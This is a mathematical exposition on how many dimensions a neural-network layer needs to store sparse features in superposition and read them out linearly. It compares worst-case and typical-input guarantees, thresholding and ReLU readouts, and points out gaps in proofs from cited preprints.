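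### Why about k² dimensions are enough

The construction uses a tied readout with the random ±1/√d columns described earlier. The overlap between two columns is an average of d random signs, so by Hoeffding's inequality it has absolute value above μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs of columns, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below m²e^(−dμ²/2). This bound is less than 1 when d exceeds 4 log m/μ², so a matrix with all overlaps at most μ exists for any such d. Setting μ = ε/k, as the coherence guarantee requires, gives d of about 4k² log m/ε².

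The worst input adds up k overlaps with the same sign, so each overlap has to be k times smaller to compensate. Random overlaps shrink only like 1/√d, so d has to grow by a factor of k².

The earlier figure of 98,000 dimensions, for on/off decisions with 20 active features out of a million, assumes that a randomly drawn matrix must work 99 percent of the time. If we only need one working matrix to exist, the figure falls to about 84,000.

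A construction from coding theory does much better at this size. For a prime q, the layer has q² dimensions, one for each pair (x, y) of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. Each feature gets a different polynomial f of degree at most r, with coefficients in the same range. The feature's direction has the entry 1/√q at the q positions (x, f(x)), with f(x) computed modulo q, and zeros elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree at no more than r points, so no overlap exceeds r/q. There are q^(r+1) such polynomials, so the construction provides directions for up to that many features.

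With q = 61 and r = 3, this gives 13.8 million directions in 3,721 dimensions. The overlaps are never negative, so other features can't lower a reading. The reading is at least 1 for a feature that is on and at most 20 × 3/61 = 60/61 for one that is off, so a threshold between these values classifies every feature correctly, whichever 20 are active. The margin is only 1/61, but a layer of this size can represent a million features, about 270 per dimension, with this guarantee.

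### Why far fewer dimensions are not enough

Garg and colleagues point out that a lower bound for untied readouts can't come from the overlap between feature directions. Too many directions in too few dimensions must include a pair with a large overlap, but their Proposition 9 shows that nearly parallel directions can still be readable. A proof has to use the interference matrix M, which has rank at most d. A working readout makes M close to the m × m identity, so d must be at least the lowest rank that a matrix this close to the identity can have.

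Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, gives the answer they use. Take an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal and all other entries at most η in size, where 1/√n ≤ η < ½. Its rank is at least a constant times

log n / (η² log(1/η)).

The proof starts with a simpler inequality for symmetric matrices. If such a matrix has rank d, at most d of its eigenvalues are nonzero. They add up to the trace, which is n, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their squares add up to at least n²/d. But the squares of the eigenvalues also add up to the sum of all squared entries, which is at most n + n(n−1)η². Hence

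d ≥ n / (1 + (n−1)η²).

If η is at most 1/√n, the rank is more than n/2. For larger η, this argument gives a lower bound of only about 1/η², which does not depend on n.

Alon gets the logarithm by raising every entry of the matrix to a power s. The diagonal entries stay 1, and the others shrink to at most η^s, which equals 1/√n when s = log n/(2 log(1/η)). The new matrix therefore has rank at least n/2. Its rank is also at most the binomial coefficient "d+s−1 choose s", which is at most (e(d+s)/s)^s, so this last quantity must be at least n/2. Since n = η^(−2s), taking the s-th root of both sides shows that d is at least of order s/η², which is the bound. For a matrix that isn't symmetric, averaging it with its transpose at most doubles the rank.

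Now suppose a readout satisfies the requirement of Theorem 3. With only feature i on, the reading has to be within ε of 1, so M_ii is above 1 − ε. Dividing each row by its diagonal entry produces ones on the diagonal without changing the rank. With feature i off and k others on, the reading has to stay below ε in size. This rules out a row with 2k off-diagonal entries larger than ε/k, because by the pigeonhole principle at least k of them share a sign, and turning on those k features produces a reading above ε. (If features can take the value −1, any k large entries are enough, since the input can match their signs. The pigeonhole step lets the argument work for 0/1 features too.)

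The task is therefore to show that if d is too small, some row has 2k entries larger than ε/k. Applying Alon's theorem to all of M yields only one such entry, and a single interfering pair does no harm. Garg and colleagues instead apply the theorem to every principal submatrix formed by the rows and columns of r = m/(4k+1) features. Each submatrix has rank at most d, so if d is below the theorem's bound for r features with η = ε/(k(1−ε)), every set of r features contains a pair with interference above ε/k. For k = 20 and m = 1,000,000, r is about 12,300.

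Turán's theorem converts "a pair in every set" into a count. Draw a graph whose nodes are the features, and connect two features if either one's readout picks up more than ε/k from the other. Every set of r nodes contains an edge. The cheapest way to achieve this is to split the nodes into r − 1 groups of nearly equal size and connect all pairs within each group. By Turán's theorem, no graph does it with fewer edges, so there are at least

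m²/(2r) − m/2 = 2km

edges. Each edge stands for at least one large entry of M, and M has m rows, so some row has at least 2k large entries. This is the row that the requirement rules out, so d can't be that small. Substituting η and r into Alon's bound gives Theorem 3.

For very small d, large entries are far more common than this count requires. Malykhin (2024), in *On the structure of low-rank matrices that approximate the identity matrix*, considers matrices that match the identity to within ⅓ in every entry. If the rank is at most a constant times log m, a fixed fraction of all m² entries must exceed a specified threshold. So near the minimum rank, interference can't be confined to a few pairs of features.

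Alon's theorem requires η to be at least 1/√r, which is why Garg and colleagues assume ε > k^(3/2)√5/√m. For 20 active features out of a million, that means ε above 0.2. The lower bound still applies to stricter accuracy requirements, because a readout accurate to 0.1 is also accurate to 0.2, but the assumption limits how far the proven bound grows as ε shrinks. Shi and colleagues state the lower bound for fixed ε below ½ and for k of at most order log m, although the proof works for k up to order m^(1/3). Some upper limit on ε is necessary because, with 0/1 features for example, a neuron that always returns ½ is never off by more than ½.

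### The square-root limit

For 0/1 features, a shorter argument from the exact condition on the rows of M also gives k², with explicit constants. When each row is scaled so that M_ii = 1, the condition becomes N_i + P_i < 1, where N_i is the sum of the absolute values of the row's k − 1 largest negative entries and P_i is the sum of its k largest positive off-diagonal entries. The squares of the entries in these two sums therefore add up to less than 1. Every other off-diagonal entry is smaller than 1/(k−1) in absolute value, because it is no larger in absolute value than the counted entries of the same sign. The squares of all the entries in a row, including the diagonal, therefore add up to less than 2 + m/(k−1)².

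Alon's first inequality also holds for matrices that aren't symmetric, in the form (trace)² ≤ rank × (sum of squared entries). Here the trace is m, so

m/d < 2 + m/(k−1)².

The left-hand side is the number of features per dimension. If m is much larger than d, the inequality limits k to about 1 + √d. If k exceeds √m, there can be at most three features per dimension, so superposition gains little. This limit holds for any choice of feature and readout directions.

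The Welch bound on coherence comes from the same inequality, applied to AᵀA instead of BᵀA. If the columns of A have length 1, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs must add up to at least m(m−d)/d. The largest overlap is at least as large as the root of the average square, so

μ ≥ √((m−d) / (d(m−1))),

which is close to 1/√d when m is much larger than d. The coherence guarantee k < (1 + 1/μ)/2 can therefore never cover more than about (1 + √d)/2 active features.

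With a million features in 10,000 dimensions, a coherence bound can guarantee recovery of at most 50 active features. The RIP guarantee for a random matrix of this size lets ℓ1 minimization recover on the order of a thousand, depending on the constant in the guarantee. The √d limit for ℓ1 minimization is therefore a weakness of the coherence proof. But a one-step readout that works on every input can't handle more than about 100 active features, even with the best possible directions, so replacing coherence with a better condition could raise its guarantee by at most about a factor of two.

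The table gives the dimension counts for a million features with 20 active. The "Values within 0.1" row is for a linear readout of features between −1 and 1. For its lower bound, the diagonal entries of M lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the k largest absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row of M sum to less than 0.1. Its polynomial construction uses q = 401 and r = 2.

| What the readout must deliver | Enough, random columns | Enough, polynomial columns | Necessary for any columns |
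|---|---|---|---|
| On/off decisions | 84,000 | 3,721 | 361 |
| Values within 0.1 | 2,200,000 | 160,801 | 30,900 |

The random construction is useless in the second row, since a million dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own. The polynomial construction still fits six features per dimension. The remaining gaps are factors of about 10 and 5. More generally, when m is a fixed power of k, the polynomial construction needs a constant times k² dimensions for on/off decisions, which matches the lower bound up to that constant.

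### What a bias and a ReLU add

Adding a bias to a linear readout does not reduce the number of dimensions Theorem 3 requires when features take both signs. If the reading plus a bias is within ε of the truth for both z and −z, the reading without the bias is too. A real layer might still need fewer dimensions, because its neurons also have a ReLU and many features are simply on or off.

For 0/1 features, Theorem 12 of Garg and colleagues gives a lower bound on d even when the readings need not be accurate. It requires only that each feature i have a threshold t_i such that b_i·Az > t_i exactly when feature i is on, for every z with at most k ones. For k below √m, d must still be at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(m/k). Corollary 13 extends this to neurons with a bias and any increasing activation function. Such a function never reverses the order of two readings, so if a threshold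 on its output separates the inputs where a feature is on from those where it is off, some threshold on the linear reading does too. In particular, the bound applies to a ReLU readout with error below ½ on 0/1 features, because comparing its output with ½ would identify the active features.

The preprint's proof of Theorem 12 has a gap. It scales M to have ones on the diagonal, then repeats the earlier argument with 1/k in place of ε/k. This produces a row i with 2k entries larger than 1/k in absolute value, at least k of which share a sign. If those k entries are positive, turning on the corresponding features gives feature i a higher reading while it is off than when it alone is on, so no threshold works.

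The proof doesn't cover the case in which the k entries are negative. Negative entries push the reading of an absent feature below zero, where it causes no error. Turning on feature i together with k − 1 of the corresponding features lowers feature i's reading, but the argument only shows that the reading falls below 1 − (k−1)/k = 1/k, so a threshold between 0 and 1/k might still work. In the example of three directions 120 degrees apart, all interference is negative and two active features remain readable.

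Requiring entries above 2/k instead of 1/k repairs the argument. When feature i and k − 1 others are on, the reading of feature i then falls below 1 − 2(k−1)/k, which is at most 0 for k ≥ 2. The reading is 0 when no features are on, so feature i reads lower in a case where it is on than in one where it is off, and the readout fails. The larger cutoff changes only the constant in the bound, provided k is above 4 so that 2/k stays below the ½ in Alon's theorem.

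A smaller problem is that the steps through submatrices need m to be at least of order k³, whereas Theorem 12 allows k up to √m. The inequality from the previous subsection, which already accounts for both signs, covers the remaining values of k. It gives d > (k−1)²/3 for k below √m. When k lies between m^(1/3) and √m, log(m/k)/log k is between 1 and 2, so this bound has the rate that Theorem 12 claims. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds for all k from 5 to √m.

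Corollary 13 depends on the activation function being increasing. Suppose that feature j has the one-dimensional direction 2^(j−1). The activation h is then a whole number whose binary digits are the feature values. An activation function that returns 1 when the integer part of its input is odd and 0 when it is even would read feature i exactly from h/2^(i−1). This would store any number of features in one dimension without requiring sparsity, provided the layer could hold a number with m binary digits.

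As this example suggests, the information can fit in fewer dimensions than the k² bound requires. Shi and colleagues give a counting bound: if each coordinate lies between −R and R and values closer than δ are indistinguishable, d coordinates can distinguish at most (1 + 2R/δ)^d messages. Specifying which 20 of a million features are active takes about 338 bits, which fit into 43 coordinates of 8 bits each. A one-step readout still needs the 361 dimensions in the table, even at unlimited precision, because each neuron can divide the activation space with only one flat boundary.

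Corollary 13 shows that the lower bound of Theorem 3 still holds when a decoder applies one increasing function after its linear map. Shi and colleagues write that the bound doesn't apply to a decoder with additional nonlinear computation, which is right for decoders with several steps but not for this one. Corollary 13 applies to standard sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split a model's activations into features, because their encoder consists of a linear map, a bias and a ReLU. Transformers can implement iterative sparse decoding across their layers, so Vompa (2026) argues in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* that a language model could pack features more densely than a standard sparse autoencoder can read.

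Vompa also suggests that this limit could explain why sparse autoencoders trained on language-model activations fail on new combinations of familiar features, but this is a conjecture. The k² bound concerns the worst combination, and Vompa shows that order k log m dimensions are enough when the directions are random and the combination is fixed in advance. He also extends his argument to encoders that keep only the k largest readings. The proof of Corollary 13 doesn't cover these encoders, because each output depends on the other readings as well as its own.

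### Why a ReLU can still make a large difference

The earlier example of an antipodal pair, two features with opposite directions in a single dimension, seems to contradict all this. Shi and colleagues calculate how well ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) read the pair from h = z_1 − z_2 when each feature is on independently with probability p. Both readouts are off by 1 when both features are on and exact otherwise, so each feature has a mean squared error of p². A 0/1 feature has variance p(1−p), and the share of it that the readout explains is

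R² = 1 − p²/(p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p).

At p = 0.01, that is about 99 percent. Even with a bias, a linear readout has an R² of at most the squared correlation between z_1 and h. Their covariance is p(1−p) and h has variance 2p(1−p), so this limit is ½ for every p, which makes the ReLU look essential.

If at most one feature is on, the linear reading h is already enough to detect feature 1. It is 1 when feature 1 is on, 0 when neither is, and −1 when feature 2 is on, so any threshold between 0 and 1 identifies feature 1 without error. The ReLU only replaces the −1 with a 0, which corrects the value but doesn't make feature 1 easier to detect. The best linear readout with a bias, h/2 + ¼, returns ¾, ¼ and −¼. It is off by ¼ every time, but its reading is still highest when feature 1 is on. When both features are on, h is 0, the same as when neither is, so no decoder can tell these two cases apart,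 with or without a ReLU.

R² and Theorem 12 don't contradict each other because they concern different things. R² penalizes wrong values, averaged over inputs that rarely have two active features. Theorem 12 concerns whether a threshold can make every on/off decision correctly. A ReLU can raise R² from ½ to nearly 1 without changing whether such a threshold exists.

The difference between the two grows as features are packed more densely. Shi and colleagues show that for m uncorrelated features of equal variance in d dimensions, the total squared error of any linear readout is at least m − d times that variance. The average R² is therefore at most d/m, however sparse the features are. This limit is ½ for the antipodal pair. For a million independent features in the 3,721-dimensional polynomial layer, it is 0.4 percent, even though a threshold on each reading is always right when at most 20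 features are on. A researcher who judged linear probes on such a layer by explained variance would conclude that it stores almost nothing. As Shi and colleagues note, a low score for a linear probe doesn't show that the feature is absent.

A bias and a ReLU do reduce the number of dimensions needed in one case, when only one 0/1 feature can be active at a time. Two dimensions are then enough for any m. If the m feature directions are evenly spaced around a circle, the readout for feature i gives 1 when feature i is active and at most cos(2π/m), which is less than 1, when another feature is. A bias and a ReLU can remove everything up to that value, and larger weights can scale what remains back to 1, so the neuron returns exactly 1 or 0. By Alon's theorem, a linear readout with error below ¼ would still need order log m dimensions. Theorem 12 doesn't apply at k = 1, where log k is zero.

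This readout needs precise activations. With 100 features, its weights have to be about 500 times as large as those of the tied readout, so an error of 0.001 in the activations can shift the output by about 0.5. The readout also fails once two features can be active at the same time. The directions of feature i's two neighbours add up to 2cos(2π/m) times the direction of feature i, which is almost twice that direction for 100 features. The neuron for feature i therefore responds more strongly when both neighbours are active than when feature i is active alone.

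## How much easier is the readout if only typical inputs must be read correctly?

If only typical inputs must be read correctly, a tied readout needs about k log m dimensions instead of about k² log m, the same order as ℓ1 minimization. The uniform guarantee requires more because it must cover inputs whose active features all push one reading in the same direction. Such inputs exist in a crowded layer, but a randomly chosen input is very unlikely to be one.

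### Why interference usually grows like √k

When feature i is off and k others are on with value 1, its tied reading is a sum of k overlaps. If the directions are random, each overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative, with typical size 1/√d. The overlaps mostly cancel, as in a random walk, so their sum typically has size √k/√d rather than k/√d. With 100 active features in 10,000 dimensions, the typical interference is 0.1. If all 100 overlaps had size 0.01 and the same sign, the interference would be 1, as large as the reading of a feature that is on.

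A layer has to read all m features at once, so what matters is the largest of m interference sums. A sum of many small random terms is roughly Gaussian, and the largest of m Gaussian values is at most about √(2 log m) times their typical size. For a million features that factor is about 5. Every reading therefore stays within ε of the truth if

√(k/d) · √(2 log m) < ε, or d > 2k log m/ε².

The cancellation depends on the signs of the terms z_j(a_i·a_j). These signs can vary because the feature values have random signs, the active features are randomly selected, or the directions are random. In a trained network with on/off features, the directions are fixed and the feature values are never negative, so only the selection of active features can be random. The terms then cancel only if feature i's positive and negative overlaps with all the other features balance.

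### One-step thresholding

Coherence is relevant to a network layer because, although the best-known coherence theorems concern ℓ1 minimization, another covers the layer's own kind of decoder. *Why Gabor Frames?* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2010) studies this decoder as one-step thresholding, which computes Aᵀh and declares feature i active if |a_i·h| exceeds a threshold λ. This is a tied readout followed by a threshold, and the absolute value is unnecessary if feature values are never negative.

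Their theorem uses two numbers. One is the mutual coherence μ, which they call worst-case coherence. The other is the average coherence,

ν = (1/(m−1)) · max over i of |Σ_{j≠i} a_i·a_j|.

This averages each feature's signed overlaps with all the others, then picks the feature whose average is furthest from zero. It takes less computation than μ because we can add up all the feature directions once, take the inner product of the total with each a_i, and subtract 1.

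A matrix with unit-length columns has the coherence property if

μ ≤ 0.1/√(2 log m) and ν ≤ μ/√d.

Take any such matrix and any k nonzero values, and choose at random which k features receive them, with every set of k features equally likely. Add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each activation, and set the threshold to

λ = max{ (10/t) μ‖z‖√(2 log m), 2σ√(log m)/(1−t) },

where t is a number between 0 and 1 that divides the margin between interference and noise. If m ≥ 128, k ≤ d/(2 log m) and every active value is larger than 2λ in size, the algorithm finds exactly the active features with probability at least 1 − 6/m. The matrix and the values are fixed, and the values can have any signs. Apart from the noise, only the positions of the active features are random.

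The proof separates the mean of the interference from its spread. On average over the random positions, an active feature with value z_j contributes z_j times feature i's mean overlap, which is at most ν in size. If we number the active features from 1 to k, the mean interference is therefore at most ν(|z_1| + … + |z_k|), which is at most ν√k‖z‖. The condition on ν keeps this bound far below the threshold.

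Bajwa and colleagues bound the spread by revealing the active features one at a time and tracking the expected interference given those revealed so far. Each step changes this expectation by at most about 2μ|z_j|. Azuma's inequality limits how far a sequence of this kind can drift when its steps are bounded. Here the total drift is at most of order μ‖z‖√(log m), except with a probability of order 1/m² for each feature. If the k active features all have value 1, ‖z‖ is √k, so the spread is of order μ√k, up to a factor of √(log m), compared with μk in the worst case.

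For features with value 1 and no noise, t can approach 1, and the requirement that values exceed 2λ becomes

k < 1/(800 μ² log m).

The uniform coherence guarantee covers every input with up to about 1/(2μ) active features, a limit that grows like √d when μ is near its minimum. If the active features are in random positions and the average coherence is also low, the limit for a one-step readout grows like d/log m instead.

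The polynomial construction from the previous section shows why μ alone isn't enough. Its overlaps are never negative, and in the layer with 3,721 dimensions they average 1/61. ν is also 1/61, about 20 times what the coherence property permits for that matrix. If 61 randomly chosen features are on, an absent feature reads 1 on average, the same as a feature that is on by itself. The limit on k therefore stays at about √d even for random inputs. A fixed bias could subtract this average only if the number of active features never changed.

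Reversing the directions of a random half of the features, along with their readout directions, removes the problem. Some overlaps become negative and balance the positive ones, while the absolute values of the overlaps, and hence μ, stay the same. *Two are better than one* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Mixon, 2011) gives an algorithm that lowers average coherence in this way without changing worst-case coherence.

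The factor 800 makes the theorem much weaker numerically than its scaling suggests. It covers a larger k than the uniform guarantee only if 1/μ exceeds about 400 log m. With at least two features per dimension, the Welch bound limits 1/μ to √m, so meeting this condition requires more than about 50 million features. For a million features with random directions, the coherence property would require about 150,000 dimensions, however few features are active. Bajwa and colleagues note that their constant 10 is conservative. *Model Selection* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2009) required active values to exceed 96μ‖z‖√(2 log m), and the 2010 version lowers the 96 to 20 when there is no noise.

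The theorem doesn't require the RIP. Thresholding can identify the active features even when their directions are linearly dependent, whereas ℓ1 methods may then have no unique solution. *Why Gabor Frames?* also compares the theorem with a result of Candès and Plan for the lasso, a form of ℓ1 minimization for noisy data that balances the fit to h against the sum of absolute values. That result also allows k of order d/log m on suitable matrices, but it requires the feature values to be independent and symmetric around zero. On/off features, which matter for networks, are never negative, so the thresholding theorem covers them but the lasso result does not.

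Low worst-case and average coherence even imply a typical-input form of the RIP. *Two are better than one* proves that if μ is at most 1/(164 log m) and ν is at most μ/√d, then A nearly preserves the length of most k-sparse vectors. If we shuffle the entries of any k-sparse vector into random positions, A changes its squared length by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ with probability above 1 − 4k/m², provided that 2k log m is at most both d and δ²/(100μ²). This form is easier to certify than the ordinary RIP because we only need to compute the two coherences.

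### Weak features next to strong ones

The threshold λ is proportional to ‖z‖, the length of the whole feature vector, so a strong feature raises the level that every weaker feature has to exceed. Suppose that, of a million features, nine have value 1, one has value 0.1, and the rest are absent. With random directions, the nine strong features cause interference of typical size 3/√d on each absent feature, and the largest interference among the million is nearly five times that. The weak feature reads about 0.1, so d has to be about 21,000 just for this reading to match the largest interference. If all ten features had value 1, d would only have to be about 240.

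Without noise, the guarantees for ℓ1 minimization don't depend on the features' relative strengths, because any solution must satisfy Az′ = h and so account for the strong features' whole contribution to h. A thresholding neuron doesn't subtract that contribution, so strong features can interfere with its readout of weak ones.

Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2008), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, express this cost through the minimum-to-average ratio,

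MAR = (smallest active z_j²) / (‖z‖²/k).

It is 1 when all active values have the same size, and 0.011 in the example with one weak feature. The comparison covers three ways of finding the active features when A has independent Gaussian entries and each activation has noise of variance 1: thresholding, the lasso, and an exhaustive search over all sets of k features. This version of thresholding keeps the k features with the largest |a_i·h|, so its threshold adapts to the input. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is ‖z‖²/d.

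| | Thresholding | Lasso | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions with noise | enough: 8(1+SNR)/(MAR·SNR) · k log(m−k) | no exact threshold given | necessary: 2/(MAR·SNR) · k log(m−k) + k − 1 |
| Dimensions as SNR grows | enough: (8/MAR) · k log(m−k) | enough and necessary: 2k log(m−k) + k + 1 | necessary: more than k |
| Ten equal features out of a million, high SNR | 1,110 | 290 | more than 10 |
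| Same, but one feature at 0.1 | 99,600 | 290 | more than 10 |

The formulas describe the limit of large m and k, so the last two rows only indicate the scale. The lasso threshold comes from Wainwright's *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, which proves that the lasso succeeds with high probability above this threshold and fails below it.

The factor 1 + SNR in the thresholding formula is the variance in the reading of an absent feature, where noise contributes 1 and interference contributes ‖z‖²/d, which is the SNR. Making every feature stronger increases the interference along with the signal, so beyond some point it no longer helps. Thresholding therefore still needs order k log m dimensions when the noise vanishes, while the lower limit for an exhaustive search drops to about k.

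When activations are very noisy, most of the disturbance is noise that no decoder can subtract, so thresholding needs only about four times as many dimensions as the minimum for any method. At high SNR, it needs at most about 4/MAR times as many dimensions as the lasso. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that the lasso's main advantage at high SNR is that it can detect small values, since the number of dimensions thresholding needs already depends on k and m in the same way.

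They also simulated thresholding with 100 features, up to 20 of them active, and between 25 and 1,000 dimensions, running 1,000 trials per setting. Their formula matched the settings at which the success rate dropped below about 99.5 percent. But with 100 features, the formula gives more than 100 dimensions when three or more are active, so most of these settings had no superposition.

Another theorem of Bajwa and colleagues states that, when some features are too weak to be found reliably, thresholding with high probability still reports no absent feature as active and finds every feature whose value exceeds 2λ. *Two are better than one* calls the level determined by μ‖z‖ the "self-interference floor". The readout can miss a weak feature below this floor even though the network has stored it and the same readout would find it if the strong features were off.

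A neuron can't adjust its bias to ‖z‖ for each input. For activations without noise, Bajwa and colleagues replace ‖z‖ in the threshold with the length of h, which the decoder can measure. A network can achieve the same effect through normalization. As Vompa explains, RMSNorm rescales each activation vector to length √d, which leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged. A fixed bias after this step is equivalent to a threshold proportional to the original length of h. This threshold keeps absent features off at any overall scale, but it still misses weak features.

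### A bound for random directions

Vompa's bound for random directions has much smaller constants. It assumes that each direction is an independent, uniformly random unit vector. The set of k active features is fixed before anyone draws the directions, and the feature values are between −1 and 1 and don't depend on them. Without noise, all m tied readings are then within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

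d ≥ 2k log(2m/δ)/ε².

In this section δ is a failure probability, except where it measures the RIP.

The proof makes the random-walk argument rigorous. For a fixed a_i and a random a_j, the overlap U = a_i·a_j satisfies E[e^(sU)] ≤ e^(s²/(2d)) for every number s, as a Gaussian variable with variance 1/d would. The overlaps with different active features are independent, so we can multiply their bounds. Markov's inequality then shows that the interference on feature i reaches ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). Multiplying this probability by the number of features m and setting the result equal to δ gives the bound.

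When activations are noisy, interference and noise share the error budget. Reserving a fraction α of that budget for noise divides the required number of dimensions by (1−α)², so reserving half quadruples the dimensions. The noise in each activation must also shrink like 1/√(log m) as the number of features m grows, because more readings mean more chances for an error.

Vompa tested how closely the theory predicts failure rates. The simulations used 512 to 4,096 features, 64 to 512 dimensions, 2 to 24 active features and error limits from 0.1 to 0.9, with 40,000 trials for each combination. The prediction came from a Gaussian approximation that is slightly sharper than the bound. Vompa compared only settings with at least 100 failures, which kept random variation in the measured rate near 10 percent but limited the comparison to failure rates of at least 0.25 percent. The predictions got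 closer to the measured rates as failures became rarer. For two active features of equal strength, the prediction was too high because a single large overlap causes both readings to fail and the calculation counts it twice.

These results support the formula when directions are random, as it assumes. They don't test whether it also holds for trained directions, and Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

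For a numerical comparison, take a million features with 10 active, an error limit of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01. Vompa's bound gives

d = 2 · 10 · log(2 · 10⁸)/0.25 ≈ 1,530.

A coherence bound guarantees the same accuracy on every input only if all overlaps are at most 0.05. Random columns achieve this with probability 0.99 once d is about 25,800, which is 17 times the dimension needed for a typical input. Vompa's Gaussian approximation lowers the figure for a typical input slightly, to about 1,320.

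The layer needs fewer dimensions if it only has to decide which features are on. Any of the 999,990 absent features could produce a false positive, but only 10 active features could be missed, so the threshold should be closer to 1 than to 0. Applying Vompa's tail bound separately to the two kinds of error gives an optimal threshold of about 0.63 and about 980 dimensions.

With 1,530 dimensions, some inputs are still misread. Any feature is misread when it is off and the ten others whose overlaps with it are most positive are on. In a random layer of this size, those ten overlaps add up to about 1.1, so the feature's readout is higher than it would be if only that feature were on.

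Vompa's failure probability covers the random choice of directions as well, so it isn't a guarantee for any particular matrix. We can get a guarantee for most random matrices by lowering δ to 0.0001, which raises the bound slightly, to about 1,900 dimensions. On average over all matrices, at most one input in 10,000 then fails, so at most one percent of matrices can fail on more than one percent of inputs. A trained matrix isn't drawn at random, so we can't tell from this argument whether it fails on more than one percent of inputs.

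For a trained matrix with known directions, we can estimate the failure rate more directly by drawing random sets of active features and counting how often the readout fails. If 300 independent draws produce no failure, the failure rate on such inputs is below one percent with 95 percent confidence. Unlike the row condition from earlier, which covers every input, this result applies only to the distribution we sampled from.

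### Which inputs does a network need to read?

Between one fixed input and every possible input there is a range of intermediate guarantees. Suppose a layer with random directions has to work on a list of N sets of active features, chosen without reference to the directions. The probability that some set on the list fails is at most N times the probability for a single set, so it is enough to have

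d ≥ 2k (log(2m/δ) + log N)/ε².

The table gives the result for the same example, with features that are either 0 or 1.

| Sets of ten features that must all work | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,530 |
| A million | 2,630 |
| A trillion | 3,740 |
| All 2.8 × 10⁵³ | 11,400 |

The last row recovers the k² of the uniform guarantee, because the logarithm of the number of possible sets is about k log(m/k) and the formula multiplies it by another k. Counting sets also improves on the 25,800 from coherence, which assumes that an input can combine ten overlaps that are all as large as the largest one in the matrix. But covering a trillion sets takes only about two and a half times as many dimensions as covering one, so a network can store its features much more densely if only a tiny fraction of the 10⁵³ combinations must be read correctly.

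Some features occur together far more often than they would in the random selections that one-step thresholding assumes. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December". Suppose that ten features always occur together and that each overlaps an eleventh by 0.1. Whenever the ten are on, the eleventh is read as 1 although it is off. With a million features, these overlaps hardly affect ν, and a uniformly random selection would almost never include all ten, but the error would occur every time this group appears in the data.

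Vompa's bound still holds when features co-occur, as long as their directions don't depend on which features occur together. The bound applies to every fixed set of features, so it also applies on average to any distribution over sets, including one in which the same ten features always occur together. Training makes the directions depend on co-occurrence, because it adjusts them to the data.

That dependence can help or harm the readout. A network can give large overlaps to features that never occur together, so the interference never arises. The antipodal pair does this with an overlap of −1. Vompa cites work in which features that often co-occur have similar directions, so each raises the other's reading when both are present. But if "December" raises the reading of "Christmas", it also does so in a text about December that is unrelated to Christmas. And in a text about "Christmas in July",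 Vompa's example of an unusual combination, the reading of "Christmas" isn't raised by "December".

Training minimizes an average loss, and feature combinations that never occur contribute nothing to it. A typical-input guarantee is therefore the better model of what training rewards, as long as "typical" refers to the network's actual data. A uniform guarantee is more relevant when someone can choose the input, since an attacker can look for features whose interference adds up. It also covers new combinations of familiar features, whose frequencies are not available from the training data. A readout that passes every test on ordinary text can still violate the row condition. If it does, it will misread some combination of at most k features, although the network may never encounter that combination.

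## What must hold of stored features for the next layer to compute with them?

The next layer must be able to read every feature with an error well below ½, and the network must remove the remaining error before it builds up over several layers. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise for networks that compute logical functions of 0/1 features, such as "features 1 and 2 are both on", while keeping both the inputs and the results in superposition. The paper examines how accurately a linear readout must recover each feature before further layers can build on it, whereas compressed sensing is concerned with whether some decoder can recover the feature vector.

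### Three notions of a linearly represented feature

The weakest notion requires only that a threshold can tell whether the feature is on. A feature is weakly linearly represented if some readout direction b_i gives a higher reading b_i·h on every input where the feature is on than on every input where it is off. For 0/1 features with at most k active, this is the row condition from earlier, M_ii − N_i > P_i.

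The notion that Hänni and colleagues use in their theorems also limits the error. Features are ε-linearly represented if there are readout directions b_i and biases c_i such that

|b_i·h + c_i − z_i| < ε

for every feature i and every allowed input. If ε is below ½, the readings for "on" and "off" are at least 1 − 2ε apart.

They attribute a third notion, ReLU-linear representation, to Elhage and colleagues. A ReLU is applied to all m readings, and the distance between the resulting vector and the true feature vector, averaged over inputs, must be below ε.

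Neither of the last two notions implies the other. If at most one feature of the antipodal pair is again active, a ReLU readout is exact, so the ReLU-linear error is zero, but the best linear readout is off by ¼. Conversely, suppose a million linear readings are each off by only 0.01, half of them upwards. The upward errors that pass through the ReLU form a vector of length about 7, which is longer than the true feature vector with 20 active features, whose length is about 4.5.

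Hänni, Mendel and Vaintrob discussed this difference in an earlier post, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*. If one of m features is on, an output of all zeros has a squared error of 1, while an output that is off by ε everywhere has a squared error of mε². With ε = 0.1 and more than 100 features, the zeros have the lower error, although only the other output shows which feature is on. Minimizing squared error therefore also leads to storing fewer features. If the directions are random and one feature is on at a time, the n-th stored feature adds interference of order n/d to the loss, so storing more than about d features no longer lowers the loss. Exponentially many features can be stored if the only requirement is that each reading be within ε of the correct value.

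### Why a threshold is not enough

Hänni and colleagues state in Theorem 9 that the next layer, however wide, cannot always make the AND of two weakly represented features separable. In their example, the activations are all points (x_1, x_2) with both coordinates between −1 and 1. Feature 1 is on when x_1 > 0, and feature 2 is on when x_2 > 0. Some points where both features are on lie arbitrarily close to points where one is off. The output of a ReLU layer changes continuously, so no readout can jump from near 0 to near 1 between them. This rules out an ε-linear representation of the AND for any ε below ½.

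However, weak representation doesn't require a jump. The smaller of x_1 and x_2 is positive exactly when both features are on, and three neurons can compute it:

min(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(−x_1) − ReLU(x_1 − x_2).

The AND in this example is therefore separable after one layer, and the printed proof sketch fails.

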